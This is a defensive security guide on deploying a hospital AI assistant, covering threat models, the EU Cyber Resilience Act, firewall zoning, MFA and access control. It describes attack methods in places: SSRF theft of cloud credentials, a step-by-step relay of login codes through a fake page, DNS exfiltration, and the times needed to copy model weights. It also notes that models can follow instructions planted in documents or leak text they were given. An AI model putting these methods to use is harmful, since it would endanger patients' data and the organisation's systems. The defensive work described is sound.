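A project's security policy shows which reports the developer accepts as vulnerabilities and which it rejects. Each rejection leaves a problem for the deployer to handle. Shostack gives the example of Cursor, an AI program for writing code. Karol Mazurek, of the security company Afine, reported a way for other software to use Cursor to get around the privacy permissions on Apple computers. The developers replied that this was outside their threat model, and they had no plans to fix it. Without a published threat model, customers couldn't tell whether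 the developers had decided this beforehand or were making an excuse.

The team can treat every warning in a deployment guide as an assumption about the environment. For example, vLLM's advice to put a reverse proxy in front of the server means vLLM will not filter requests itself.

Past vulnerabilities show where defences have failed. The team should sort them by the boundary that the attacker crossed and look for boundaries that recur. If a gateway has had several flaws that let callers run commands on its machine, that boundary is probably weak, and the hospital should keep other secrets off the machine even after installing the patches. The number of published flaws is a poor guide on its own, because more people look for flaws in popular projects. A clean record doesn't show that software is secure either, since Kohnfelder and Shostack point out that severe flaws can go unnoticed for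 years because no attacker has bothered to look.

They also warn that reconstructing a complete threat model is a major undertaking, even with all the source code, because developers don't record every choice and the code doesn't contain operating procedures. The hospital's team can keep the job manageable by covering only the connections in its diagram. It should mark each entry as stated by the developer, inferred from documents or tested on the hospital's own system, so that nobody later mistakes a guess for a fact.

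The hospital's team can write much of the threat model for the weights without the developer. It can assume that the model may follow instructions in any text it receives, may reveal anything in that text, and will sometimes be wrong. But only the developer knows what went into the training data and whether someone tampered with it. NSA and its partners ask deployers to examine the list of data sources when one is available, and to inspect downloaded models in a separate, secure area before using them. If the developer publishes no such list, the hospital has to record that risk and decide whether to accept it.

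A commercial developer may refuse to provide a threat model because it considers it confidential, in which case the deployer can offer to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Kohnfelder and Shostack think this is better than nothing, although it is cumbersome for customers still comparing products and loses the benefit of wide review. If the developer has no threat model, the deployer can ask it to state in writing which attackers the product does not defend against, which machines it expects to be able to reach the product, and which passwords and keys the product stores and what someone can do with each. The deployer learns something useful even if the developer can't answer.

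When a system combines parts from several suppliers, Kohnfelder and Shostack argue that threat models for the parts help a customer understand the security of the whole. Mavaddat, in *Should We Publish Threat Models?*, replies that a secure component doesn't make the larger system secure, because customers may combine it with others in ways its developer never considered. The hospital's restricted contracts illustrate his point. The database's makers can reasonably expect the chat application to request only what the nurse may see, while the application's makers can expect the database to return only permitted documents. Both threat models could be accurate, and the nurse would still be shown a restricted contract. But by comparing the two documents, the hospital could spot the conflict before that happened. The deployer therefore has to write the threat model for the combined system, drawing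 on those from the suppliers.

### Contract terms, and when to decline the product

NSA and its partners supply no wording for contracts, but other bodies have gone further. According to Kohnfelder and Shostack, Australian guidance for buyers of industrial control technology calls for a "full and detailed threat model". They also point to an American health-sector council's model contract for medical technology, whose clause on secure design may require a threat model to exist. The buyer also needs a copy, because the people setting up the firewall can't use a threat model that stays with the supplier.

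A deployer could put these terms in its contract:

- Before acceptance, the supplier delivers a threat model for the exact version it is selling, with the items listed earlier. The deployer may show it to auditors and security testers.
- The supplier revises the document whenever a release changes a connection, a default setting or an assumption, whenever a security incident reveals a new method of attack, and at least once a year.
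- The supplier reports vulnerabilities and security incidents within a fixed number of days, including those in components it obtained from others.
- The supplier provides a list of components and the date on which security updates will end.
- The deployer may test the installation, and the supplier must respond to the findings.
- If a defence in the threat model turns out to be missing, the supplier repairs it at its own expense or the deployer may end the contract.

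Small customers may not have the bargaining power to get all of this. The hospital should insist on receiving the document and being told promptly about vulnerabilities, because it can do much of the other work itself, including testing.

A missing threat model isn't enough reason to reject a product. Kohnfelder and Shostack want every developer to publish one, but they don't claim that a product without one is insecure. NSA and its partners allow an organisation to use parts of the supply chain that fall short of the organisation's standards if it understands and accepts the risk. A deployer should decline a product if it depends on an assumption that the deployer can't make true, failure would cause serious harm, and no other control would limit the damage. The deployer should also decline a component that holds powerful keys if the developer issues no security updates or won't explain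 who can use those keys.

Sometimes giving up a feature is enough. Microsoft advises that teams rethink any feature they can't defend without unacceptable harm to the people it affects. If the hospital can't keep patient details out of questions to the outside provider, it can switch off that fallback and keep the rest of the assistant. Staff would then have to search the documents by hand when the local model is down.

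### The argument over publishing threat models

Deployers would have less to reconstruct if developers published their threat models, as Shostack has urged in talks and on his blog. In their paper, he and Kohnfelder argue that customers must guess at facts the designers already know, and that mistakes about who is responsible for a boundary are a common source of vulnerabilities. Publication would let buyers compare products and would reward developers for careful work. Shostack and Kohnfelder consider the extra effort small for a developer that already has a threat model.

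Kohnfelder and Shostack list examples of published threat models, including those for curl, a program for transferring data, the container manager Kubernetes, and Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages with AI. After Shostack's appeal, OWASP's Cornucopia project followed with a public threat model for its online game, which Sydseter announced in *OWASP Cornucopia is publishing it’s darkest secrets!* These examples show that developers can publish threat models, but not that doing so made customers safer. Kohnfelder and Shostack call their work a position paper and leave measuring the effects and costs to later research. They also have a professional interest in the subject because they have written books on it.

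Critics object that a threat model would be a roadmap for attackers. Kohnfelder and Shostack answer that it describes how a developer has secured a product, and that when publication seems dangerous, there is usually a real vulnerability to fix. They have met a true dilemma only where a developer had to keep an old weakness for compatibility. They also cite Natanz, the Iranian nuclear site, where secrecy failed to keep out the Stuxnet malware. That example shows that a determined attacker can overcome secrecy, though secrecy may still make attacks harder.

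Mavaddat thinks the details that make a threat model useful also make it dangerous to publish. An attacker can benefit from knowing which threats the developer treated as urgent, how the system handles errors and what it does when a part fails, but removing these details may leave a checklist of little use. The hospital's fallback is one such detail, since an attacker who knows about it has a reason to overload the local model. But it belongs in the hospital's own threat model, which the hospital should keep private. The developers of vLLM and Qdrant would reveal much less by publishing theirs, because an attacker can already install a copy of either and study how it behaves. Mavaddat's objection is stronger for hosted services, whose inner workings outsiders can't examine.

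Developers also worry about liability, because a published threat model describes what a product defends against, and a customer or regulator could later hold the company to it. Kohnfelder and Shostack acknowledge that American regulators might consider a claim to have dealt with every threat deceptive. They recommend a final review before publication, possibly with lawyers. A specific, honest threat model that states what it excludes should carry less risk than such a claim. Some risk would remain, but customers have little reason to want it removed, because it gives the company more reason to keep the description accurate.

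Mavaddat also fears that developers might write threat models to look complete to outsiders, and that customers might mistake a developer's intentions for guarantees. He thinks a misleading threat model can be worse than none. Kohnfelder and Shostack reply that obvious omissions would warn buyers. That only works if buyers can recognise an omission, and a small hospital may not be able to. A simpler check is to look for at least one threat that the product doesn't stop and at least one thing the deployer has to do. If the document includes neither, it was probably written to promote the product.

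### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to write much of what a threat model contains, but most of that goes to regulators. Shostack writes that the Act seems to require developers to publish threat models, and his paper with Kohnfelder describes one of its duties as tantamount to that, but the legal text doesn't support this reading.

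Under Article 13, a manufacturer has to assess the cybersecurity risks of its product, considering the intended use, foreseeable uses, the operating environment and the assets to protect. It must document the assessment and update it as appropriate during the product's support period, which is normally at least five years. The assessment and a description of the system's architecture form part of the technical documentation, which the manufacturer has to keep available to market surveillance authorities (the national regulators that check products) for at least ten years. Article 13 doesn't oblige the manufacturer to publish the assessment or give it to customers.

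Annex II lists the shorter set of information that customers get. It includes the product's intended purpose and security properties, instructions for secure installation and updates, and the date when support ends. The manufacturer also has to disclose known or foreseeable circumstances that could create significant cybersecurity risks, including those that arise from foreseeable misuse. Operators have left many AI servers open, so running one on an untrusted network looks like foreseeable misuse, and a manufacturer that relies on a trusted network should have to warn customers. Annex II doesn't require a data-flow diagram or a list of excluded attackers, and the manufacturer can choose whether to give customers its list of software components.

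Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, so deployers can't yet rely on it for this information. The duty to report attacks began on 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It must also inform affected users and, where necessary, explain how to protect themselves. A deployer should therefore give its suppliers the address of someone who will read such a message.

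Much of the hospital's system may fall outside these duties. The law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026. Software that customers use remotely is generally outside the Act, which probably excludes the outside provider's hosted model. Free open-source software usually doesn't count as placed on the market, even when the same company sells a nearly identical paid version, though the company then has lighter duties for the free one. The position of open-weight models is less clear. The Act defines software as computer code, and a file of learned numbers may not fit that definition. A licence that restricts how people may use or share a model could also keep it from qualifying as open source.

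The Act also excludes medical devices covered by the EU's device regulations. This exclusion probably doesn't affect the hospital's assistant, because it answers questions about internal documents, but a diagnostic product at the same hospital could come under different rules.

A company that builds a commercial assistant from free components and sells it in the EU has the full duties of a manufacturer for the finished product, including due diligence on those components. If the hospital bought such a product, the supplier would be legally required to assess the risks of the whole product. The hospital could also require a copy of the assessment in the contract, since the Act lets buyers set stricter requirements than its own.

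## Setting network boundaries around the AI system

The hospital's threat model assumes that only the gateway can reach the inference server. Neither program enforces this, so the hospital has to enforce it with network rules. NSA and its partners ask deployers to identify the security boundaries of their IT environment and how the AI system fits within them, but they don't explain how. A team can start by listing the connections the system needs and then block all others.

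### Listing the connections

A basic firewall rule names a source, a destination and a port, and the hospital's data-flow diagram supplies most of these. Such diagrams tend to leave out the services that every machine uses: DNS (which turns names into addresses), a time server, a place to send logs, and a source of updates. If the team forgets to allow one of these, the assistant may run well for weeks and then stop because the server couldn't renew a certificate.

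The list should record which side opens each connection. Most firewalls track the connections they have allowed and let replies through automatically, so the inference server can answer the gateway without a rule that lets it open connections there. If an administrator adds such a rule to let replies through, it gives an intruder on the inference server a way into the gateway, which holds the keys.

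The team should then compare the list with a month or so of recorded traffic, which will reveal jobs that run rarely. The recording can't show whether a connection is legitimate, because it will also include connections made by any intruder already on a server. Every entry on the list therefore needs a purpose and an owner, and the team should block any connection that nobody can explain.

Some connections are unnecessary. In the hospital's first design, the model store downloads new models from a public site, so the machine that holds the weights has a route to the internet. Instead, a separate staging machine could download and inspect the files, and the model store could fetch the approved ones from there. Because the store opens that connection, an intruder who takes over the staging machine can't open one into the store.

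### Dividing the network into zones

Segmentation means dividing a network into zones so that breaking into one doesn't give an attacker access to the others. The hospital could put the reverse proxy and chat application in one zone, the document database and indexing job in a second, and the inference server and model store in a third. The gateway gets its own zone because it holds the keys. The staging machine also gets its own, because it handles files that nobody has checked yet. Administrators work from a separate management network.

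NSA and its partners suggest storing model weights in "a highly restricted zone", a separate enclave used for nothing else. A deployer with secret weights needs one, but the hospital doesn't, because anyone can download the weights it uses. The enclave protects only the stored copy. The inference server has to load the weights into memory to use them, so an intruder with full control of that server can read them there.

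The hospital can create zones in its own building as virtual networks (VLANs), which share switches and cables, and put a firewall between the zones. This costs little if the equipment already supports it. VLANs give no protection if the router between the zones forwards everything, and one wrong setting on a switch can put a machine in the wrong zone. In a cloud, the usual tool is a security group, a list of permitted connections attached to each machine. Kubernetes normally lets all the programs in a cluster connect to one another. Administrators can write a network policy to restrict these connections, but it has no effect unless the cluster's networking software enforces it.

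Machines within a zone can often reach one another without crossing a firewall. This matters when a model is too large for one machine and vLLM spreads it over several. vLLM's documentation warns that all communication between those machines is insecure by default and should be on an isolated network. Part of this traffic uses PyTorch, a machine-learning library. According to the documentation, PyTorch's distributed features send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere without checks.

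A program set to use a private address may still listen on other network interfaces. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes a PyTorch component that listened on all of a machine's interfaces whatever address the operator gave it. PyTorch's developers said this was intentional, and vLLM's developers had to add a workaround. An administrator should therefore check which addresses the machine is listening on instead of trusting the settings file.

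### Denying all other traffic

Once the list and the zones exist, the firewall can allow the listed connections and deny the rest. These are the hospital's rules for one inference server on a single machine. The port numbers are examples, and most are the ones these programs usually use.

| Source | Destination | Port | Purpose | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff browsers | Reverse proxy | 443 | Questions and answers | Allow |
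| Reverse proxy | Chat application | 8080 | Requests that pass the proxy's checks | Allow |
| Chat application | Staff login service | 443 | Login checks | Allow |
| Chat application | Document database | 6333 | Searches | Allow |
| Chat application | AI gateway | 4000 | Questions with passages attached | Allow |
| AI gateway | Inference server | 8000 | The same text, and the answers | Allow |
| AI gateway | Outbound proxy | 3128 | Questions to the outside provider | Allow during planned shutdowns |
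| Inference server | Model store | 443 | Loading the weights | Allow |
| Indexing job | File share | 445 | Reading documents | Allow |
| Indexing job | Document database | 6333 | Adding documents | Allow |
| Model store | Staging machine | 443 | Fetching approved model files | Allow |
| Staging machine | Outbound proxy | 3128 | Downloads from the model site | Allow |
| Administrators' workstations | Management interfaces | 22, 443 | Settings and updates | Allow |
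| All AI servers | Hospital's DNS, time, log and update servers | 53, 123, 6514, 443 | Routine services | Allow |
| Staff network | Gateway, database, inference server, model store | Any | None | Deny |
| Any other machine | Inference server's internal ports | 5555, 14579, 29500 | None on a single machine | Deny |
| All AI servers | Internet, directly | Any | None | Deny |
| Anything else | Anything else | Any | None | Deny and log |

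The last row would cover the three above it, but listing the three separately still helps. Many firewalls apply the first rule that matches, so these connections stay closed even if somebody later adds a broad permission below them.

The table also shows that these rules are coarse. The chat application only searches the database, while the indexing job adds documents to it, but both use port 6333, so a firewall can't stop the chat application from adding documents. To prevent that, the hospital needs to give the chat application a read-only database key.

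A firewall between zones is easy to manage from one place. Firewalls on individual machines also control traffic within a zone. However, an intruder with administrator rights on a machine can turn off its firewall, and Docker can route traffic around it. Using both kinds requires keeping two sets of rules consistent.

Most of the harm from default denial comes from mistakes. If someone forgets to allow a connection and it fails at two in the morning, the quickest fix is a rule that allows everything, and such rules tend to stay in place. The hospital can give every emergency rule an expiry date. Before it starts blocking traffic, it can also run the firewall for a few weeks in a mode that only logs what it would block.

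### The LMCache flaw of October 2026

Port 5555 is in the table because of LMCache, an add-on that speeds up inference servers such as vLLM by storing the results of earlier processing. On 7 October 2026 the security company JFrog disclosed that anyone who could connect to LMCache's shared cache server could run code on it without logging in. No fixed version existed, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026). An attacker needed to send only one message, because the server unpacked some messages with pickle, a Python format that can run code during unpacking.

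Exposure depended on which address the server listened on. The default was the machine's loopback address, but operators who share a cache between several machines have to choose a different one. LMCache's own Kubernetes example listened on every interface, so people who copied it could expose the server without thinking about it. When LMCache ran inside a single vLLM process, it never opened the port, so the hospital could have used it this way without being exposed to the flaw.

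JFrog advised operators to keep the port on the local machine or a trusted cluster network. A firewall reduced the risk but did not remove it, because any machine that could still connect could run code. In the project's official containers, that code would run as root, the account with full administrative rights. For an operator who needed the shared cache, a boundary meant that an attack had to start from one of a few servers instead of any computer in the building.

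LMCache 0.5.6 fixes the flaw by replacing pickle with a safer format, according to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a threat bulletin published on 16 October, nine days after the disclosure. The release also moves the example deployments to the loopback address and stops running the containers as root. It changes the format of messages between machines, so operators will probably have to simultaneously upgrade all the machines that share a cache.

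Installing 0.5.6 isn't a reason to open the ports. vuln.today's *Lmcache* lists four more flaws published on the same day and doesn't mark any of them as patched. One is in a management server that listened on every interface by default and would give callers the credentials stored in its environment without requiring a login. The Hacker News reported that an administrative server in the test versions of 0.5.6 listens only on the local machine. This blocks connections from other machines but doesn't add a login.

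LMCache is not an isolated case. The Hacker News (2025) described Oligo's discovery of the same unsafe use of pickle in inference software from Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and in vLLM and SGLang. The flaw had spread as developers reused one another's code. In 2026 Orca Security, a cloud security company, published two flaws that let strangers run code on SGLang servers that had certain features open to the network. SGLang's maintainers hadn't responded to the reports, and there was no patch. A deployer can close the exposed port the same day, without waiting for the maintainers.

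### One entry point for staff, another for administrators

Staff need to reach only one address, where a reverse proxy encrypts the traffic, requires a login, and passes on only the kinds of request that the chat application needs. The *Security Considerations* documentation for OpenVINO, another model server, recommends using a reverse proxy to provide encryption and user authorisation.

The hospital also needs a filter of this kind between the gateway and the inference server. According to one version of vLLM's guide, the API key covers only addresses that begin with /v1, /v2, /inference or /cohere. Another version says the key covers only vLLM's "OpenAI-compatible API endpoints", so an operator has to read the guide for the version it runs. The filter should list the few addresses the gateway uses and reject the rest. If it lists forbidden addresses instead, any control function that an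 upgrade adds will be open.

A proxy protects a server only if people can't connect to the server directly. Roboflow, which makes image-recognition software, tells operators who put an authenticated proxy in front of its inference server to "prevent clients from bypassing it". In the hospital, the firewall does this by blocking direct connections from the staff network to the servers behind the proxy. Roboflow's server also makes its documentation and performance figures available without a key, and the company advises restricting network access to them if they are sensitive.

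A proxy can also fail in less obvious ways. It may interpret an unusually written web address differently from the server behind it, and so let through a request that reaches a forbidden function. It may cut off long answers, and someone may then open a direct route around it to stop the complaints. If the only proxy breaks down, nobody can use the assistant. Adding a second one costs money, and both need the same rules.

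Administrators should connect from separate computers. NSA and its partners recommend privileged access workstations, which are reserved for administrative work. The hospital's firewall accepts connections to management interfaces only from those machines. If a nurse opens a malicious attachment, an intruder can't use the nurse's computer to reach the gateway's settings page, even if the page's login has a flaw.

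Some products, normally including LiteLLM's gateway, serve their management pages on the same port as ordinary requests, so a firewall that filters only by port can't separate the two. The hospital would need a reverse proxy that rejects requests from the chat application to management URLs. Separation also means that an administrator can't fix a fault at night from an ordinary laptop. The hospital should set up a secure remote route before the first emergency so that staff don't improvise one.

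### Private addresses and disconnected networks

Only the hospital's own machines use the document database and the model store, so both can have private addresses. Routers on the internet don't forward traffic to these addresses, and using them in the hospital's building is free.

Setting network boundaries takes more work in a cloud, because storage and database services often have public addresses and rely on a login for protection. A private endpoint gives such a service an address inside the customer's own network. The cloud company usually charges for the endpoint by the hour and for the data that passes through it. Creating the endpoint may leave the public address open, so an administrator may have to turn that address off separately. If it stays open and DNS keeps returning it, programs will keep using it and everything will seem to work.

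A private address keeps out strangers on the internet, though an intruder on a neighbouring machine can still use it.

The hospital could go further and remove every internet route from the AI zones. It would then lose the outside provider as a fallback, and staff would have to carry in updates and new models by hand. A fully disconnected network has no link to the staff network either, so nurses would need separate terminals to ask the assistant a question. That would defeat the assistant's purpose, but full disconnection may suit a defence laboratory that holds secret model weights.

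Disconnection makes patching slower because moving files across is a chore, and the laboratory may run software with a known flaw for months. The drives that carry updates can also carry malware in and data out. Other ways in include a maintenance engineer's laptop and a wireless card that nobody knew the server had. NSA and its partners suggest disabling any communication hardware that the storage for model weights doesn't need.

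### Why outbound rules matter as much as inbound ones

Inbound rules determine who can send requests to a server. They do not restrict the connections that the server opens, which an attacker can exploit without taking over the machine.

In server-side request forgery, an attacker gives a server a web address and the server fetches it. Many programs have a legitimate reason to fetch addresses that users supply, such as importing a document or notifying another system. If the address belongs to an internal service, the request comes from a machine that the service trusts, and the attacker may get a reply from a service they couldn't have connected to directly.

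On a rented cloud machine, the most valuable target for an attacker is often the metadata service, which programs on the machine use to obtain temporary credentials for the organisation's cloud account. The service accepts requests only from the machine itself. In its simplest form it requires no password, so an attacker who can make the machine send a forged request can obtain the credentials and use them from anywhere until they expire. The attacker can then do whatever the machine's identity permits, which may include reading every file the organisation stores in that cloud.

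In August 2026, a flaw in MLflow exposed some users' internal services. MLflow is an open-source program that teams use to record experiments and track model versions. It can notify another system when a model changes, and its test function sends a trial notification and shows the caller the reply. Rapid7 (2026) explains that anyone who could reach a server that didn't require a login could use this function to read replies from internal services. The flaw affected versions from 3.3.0 up to, but not including, 3.15.0. Servers with MLflow's login turned on still required valid credentials, but the login is off by default.

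NVD's *CVE-2026-64849 Detail* (2026), the US government's record of the flaw, dates from 17 August. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* quotes the security company watchTowr as saying that attacks on cloud-hosted servers began within hours of the flaw receiving its CVE number. The attackers targeted metadata services to steal cloud credentials. CISA then urged federal agencies to install the patch within two weeks, which is fast for a large organisation but far too slow against attackers who start the same day.

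MLflow already had a filter against this kind of attack. In May, GitLab's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026) had described a request forgery in the same notification feature in versions before 3.9.0, which didn't check the address at all. Version 3.10.0 began rejecting internal addresses, but according to the maintainers' advisory, which Endor Labs' *MLflow* reproduces, it checked only the address the caller entered. If the server at that address redirected to an internal one, MLflow followed the redirect. Version 3.15.0 checks every address MLflow connects to. In September, researchers reported four more ways around the check, which relied on IPv4 addresses written inside IPv6 ones, and version 3.16.0 closed those.

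The developers had to recognise every form in which a forbidden address could appear. A network rule that lists the permitted destinations avoids that problem. Suppose an organisation's MLflow server only notifies one internal chat system. If the firewall allows only that connection, the server can't contact the attacker's site and so never receives the redirect, even if nobody knows about the flaw yet.

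The firewall between zones can't protect the metadata service, because traffic to the service doesn't cross it. The deployer can instead block requests to the service on the machine or turn the service off. If programs need the service, some clouds can require them to request a token first, in a way that most forged requests can't imitate. The hospital's servers are in its own building and have no metadata service, but a forged request there could still reach the document database or a settings page.

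Outbound rules can also stop an attack that runs code. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* describes a flaw in LMDeploy, another inference server, that let the caller choose which machine the server received messages from. Because the server unpacked those messages with pickle, an attacker could make it connect to their own machine and run the code it received. If the server can't open connections to unknown machines, the code never arrives. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.16.0.

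### Restricting outbound traffic by name

Ordinary firewall rules use numeric addresses, which suits connections inside the hospital, but the outside model provider may change its addresses without notice or share them with other companies. The hospital therefore sends outbound traffic through a proxy that permits destinations by name. The gateway sends the provider's name to the proxy, which looks up the address and makes the connection. The proxy also lets the staging machine connect to the model download site, and it blocks all other outbound connections.

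Some products check only the name that a program sends when it starts an encrypted connection. An intruder can send a permitted name while connecting to a different address, so a proxy that does its own lookup of the name is safer.

The permitted domain names should be as narrow as possible. If the hospital permits a cloud company's entire storage domain, an intruder can open an account there and copy the documents to it. A site that offers models for download may also accept uploads. The proxy can't tell one account from another unless it decrypts the traffic. Decryption gives the hospital more control, but an intruder who got into the proxy could then read patient details and the provider's key. The hospital has less reason to accept that risk if it keeps the model store, which holds the weights, disconnected from the proxy.

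DNS needs its own restriction. A program can encode stolen data in the names it looks up, and the hospital's DNS server will pass those lookups to whoever runs the domain. This is slow but fast enough to steal a password. The hospital can set the server to accept lookups from the AI zones only for names on the approved list.

### How long it takes to copy a model

Slowing outbound traffic can give a deployer time to notice a large theft. A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 140 gigabytes (1,120 gigabits). An intruder could copy it in about 19 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, but would need about 31 hours at 10 megabits per second. The table compares these times with those for other data an intruder might take, assuming the intruder can use the whole connection.

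| What the intruder copies | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at two bytes per parameter | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 31 hours |
| The same weights reduced to half a byte each | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 8 hours |
| Text of 20,000 documents, 10 kB each | 200 MB | 2 seconds | 3 minutes |
| A file of keys and passwords | 10 kB | Under a millisecond | 8 milliseconds |

The intruder can save time by reducing the precision of the weights, as in the second row. This makes the model worse, but often not by much, and he may be able to do it on the deployer's machines before he starts copying.

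The 31 hours are useful only if someone is monitoring the network, including on weekends, because a copy that starts at six on Friday evening finishes at one on Sunday morning. The limit must also cover the combined traffic of all the AI servers, or the intruder can divide the file among several connections. It should apply only to uploads, because otherwise the hospital's next model will take 31 hours to download.

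A daily limit on outgoing data would do more to protect the model's weights. If staff ask 5,000 questions a day, and each question and its passages take up 20 kilobytes, sending them all to the outside provider would use 100 megabytes. A limit of one gigabyte a day would give the hospital ten times what it needs, and copying the full weights would take 140 days. An intruder could deliberately use up the allowance and stop the fallback from working, but that would be a smaller loss than the theft of the weights.

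Neither limit protects small secrets. The provider's key can be sent out before any alarm could go off, even over a slower connection. The hospital's documents and keys matter more than its public weights, and to protect them it has to block connections to unknown destinations and keep the secrets off machines that don't need them.

### What each design protects when one component falls

Under a perimeter design, one firewall separates the organisation from the internet and the machines inside trust one another. It is cheap, and it would have kept most of the open Ollama servers off the internet. It does little once somebody is inside. Zones limit where an intruder can go, and zero trust adds a check of identity and permission to each request. The three designs give different results in the hospital:

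| The intruder controls | With an outer firewall only | With zones and default denial | With zero trust added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ward computer | He can connect to every component | He can connect only to the reverse proxy | He can act only as the person whose login he has |
| The chat application | He can connect to every component | He can use one port each on the database and gateway | He can search and ask questions but can't alter documents |
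| The gateway | He has the keys and can connect to every component | He has the keys and can reach the inference server | Much the same |
| The inference server | He can read questions and connect to every component | He can read questions and model files | Much the same |

The zones make the largest difference for the ward computer, where most intruders would probably start because the hospital has far more ward computers than AI servers. Zero trust helps most with the chat application and less with the gateway and the inference server, because those two need the keys and the text to work. A thief who copies the provider's key from the gateway can use it from home, where the hospital's network rules don't apply, unless the provider accepts the key only from the hospital's address.

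NSA and its partners ask for both boundary protection and zero trust. Boundaries remain useful in an AI installation because zero trust requires every component to check who is calling, and some AI components, including PyTorch's distributed features, can't. A deployer can add software that requires a certificate for every connection between machines, but then someone has to issue and renew the certificates, and a fault in the certificate system can stop everything at once. A small informatics team should probably build the network zones first, then add keys and permissions where the products support them, starting with the document database.

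The network rules in these designs cannot assess the meaning or purpose of a permitted question. A firewall compares addresses and ports, and a reverse proxy can also check a request's length and format. A purchasing manager might ask which supplier contracts end this year to plan renewals, while a thief with her login could send an identical request to find out which suppliers to impersonate. A firewall also cannot detect an instruction planted in a document.

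The hospital could filter requests by their wording, but an attacker can rephrase a request, and a filter strict enough to catch him may also block a nurse who asks about overdoses. The hospital is safer relying on its rule of indexing only documents that all staff may open, because the system can't retrieve a document that isn't in the index.

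## Controlling who and what may log in

A thief with the purchasing manager's login can ask the hospital's assistant anything she can, and the network rules won't stop him. The hospital must therefore make logins hard to steal and limit what each one permits. Staff log in many times a day and can each do limited harm, while administrators log in less often but can do much more. Programs have to log in even at night, when nobody is there to touch a security key.

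### How a fake site relays a login code

Multifactor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof besides the password, usually something the person has, such as a phone. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a widespread campaign in February 2026 that an attacker with little skill ran using several commercial AI services. The attacker reportedly used credentials stolen in earlier incidents to break into devices that had weak passwords and no MFA. GAO took the account from industry reporting and doesn't suggest that the devices were AI servers. Any second factor, even a code sent by text message, would probably have stopped someone who had only old passwords.

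A code is much less use against an attacker who can get the victim to type it. Suppose he copies the hospital's login page to a similar web address and emails the purchasing manager a link:

1. She enters her password on the fake page, and the attacker's server immediately enters it on the real one.
2. The real login service sends a code to her phone, as it always does.
3. She types the code into the fake page, and the attacker's server passes it on before it expires.
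4. The real service accepts the code and returns a session cookie, the piece of data that keeps a browser logged in.
5. The attacker keeps the cookie and uses the assistant as her.

A fake login page can also steal a code from an app, because the code doesn't depend on which site asked for it. Some apps instead ask the user to tap "approve", which she will do because she has just tried to log in. Others make her match a number shown on the login page, but the fake page can copy the number from the real one.

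FIDO2 is a login standard that requires no code. When the manager registers a security key, a small device that she plugs into a computer or taps against it, the device creates a pair of linked numbers for the hospital's login address. The device keeps the private number, and the login service stores the public one. At each login, the service sends a random challenge, and the browser adds the address of the page it is showing. When she touches the device, it signs the result with the private number. The service checks the signature with the public number and confirms that the challenge is the one it sent and that the address is its own.

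The attacker's fake page can forward the hospital's challenge, but the browser will only let the page request a credential for its own address, and the device has none. If the attacker did obtain a signature, it would include the wrong address and the hospital would reject it. This protection works even if the manager doesn't notice that the address is misspelt.

A passkey is the same kind of credential, usually kept on a phone or laptop or in a password manager. Many passkeys synchronise between a person's devices, which helps when someone loses a phone. But anyone who takes over the synchronising account may also get the passkeys, so administrators should use keys that can't leave the device.

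NSA and its partners ask for phishing-resistant MFA "for access to information and services", which covers nurses as well as administrators. Nurses share ward computers and wear gloves. If a login takes 30 seconds and a nurse logs in 20 times a shift, she loses ten minutes, and the ward will soon leave one account open all day. A staff badge that doubles as a security key suits nurses better than a phone, though the hospital would have to buy readers.

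FIDO2 protects the login but not the session that follows. Malware on a manager's computer can still copy her session cookie, so sessions should end after a period of inactivity, and risky actions should require her to use her security key again.

### Separate accounts for administrators

The guidance tells deployers to distinguish users from administrators and to require MFA and privileged access workstations for administrative work. That item uses only the term "MFA", but it refers to CISA's goal for phishing-resistant MFA, so the agencies did not mean codes sent by text message.

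Each administrator on the informatics team needs an everyday account for email and the assistant, and another that works only from the privileged workstation. The second account has no mailbox and can't browse the web. If the administrator opens a malicious attachment, it runs with the rights of the everyday account. A team of three could share two such workstations to save money, as long as they don't share the accounts.

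*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes an October 2026 attack on the company that makes LiteLLM, an AI gateway. The company had an experimental system in which AI agents proposed changes to its code. The system needed a token for GitHub, where the code is stored, and someone had given it one from the account of the organisation's owner. An attacker who got into the system copied the token and gained control of every repository. The owner's two-factor login didn't prevent this, because GitHub issues such tokens after the login and doesn't ask for the second factor again, even for sensitive changes. A restricted account made for that system would have limited the attacker to what the agents were allowed to do.

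### Roles and attributes

After a person logs in, the software has to determine what they may do. With role-based access control, an administrator gives rights to roles and assigns people to those roles. The hospital might have "staff", who may ask questions, "editors", who may change documents in the indexed folders, and "administrators". Anyone can read the list of members and see who has which rights.

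With attribute-based access control, the software applies a rule to facts about the person, the document and the circumstances. A hospital's rule might let someone read a contract if their department matches the contract's and they are using a hospital computer. Roles can express the same kind of policy, but a hospital with 12 departments and three levels of confidentiality would need up to 36 roles, where one rule about two attributes would do.

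The agencies prefer attribute-based access control "where feasible". It relies on accurate attributes. If the personnel system takes a month to record that someone has left purchasing, that person can read contracts for another month, and nobody can find the mistake by checking a list of members. Somebody also has to label every document. The hospital avoids these problems by indexing only documents that all staff may open, so three or four roles are enough. It would need attributes for the assistant to answer questions about restricted contracts.

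In that case the chat application would have to apply the rule to the search, before any text reaches the model. Instructing the model to withhold contracts from nurses isn't access control, because a user can often get a model to reveal text it has been given. The database would also need the user's identity. At present the chat application searches with its own key, so the database can't distinguish a nurse from a purchasing manager.

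### Requiring two people to touch the weights

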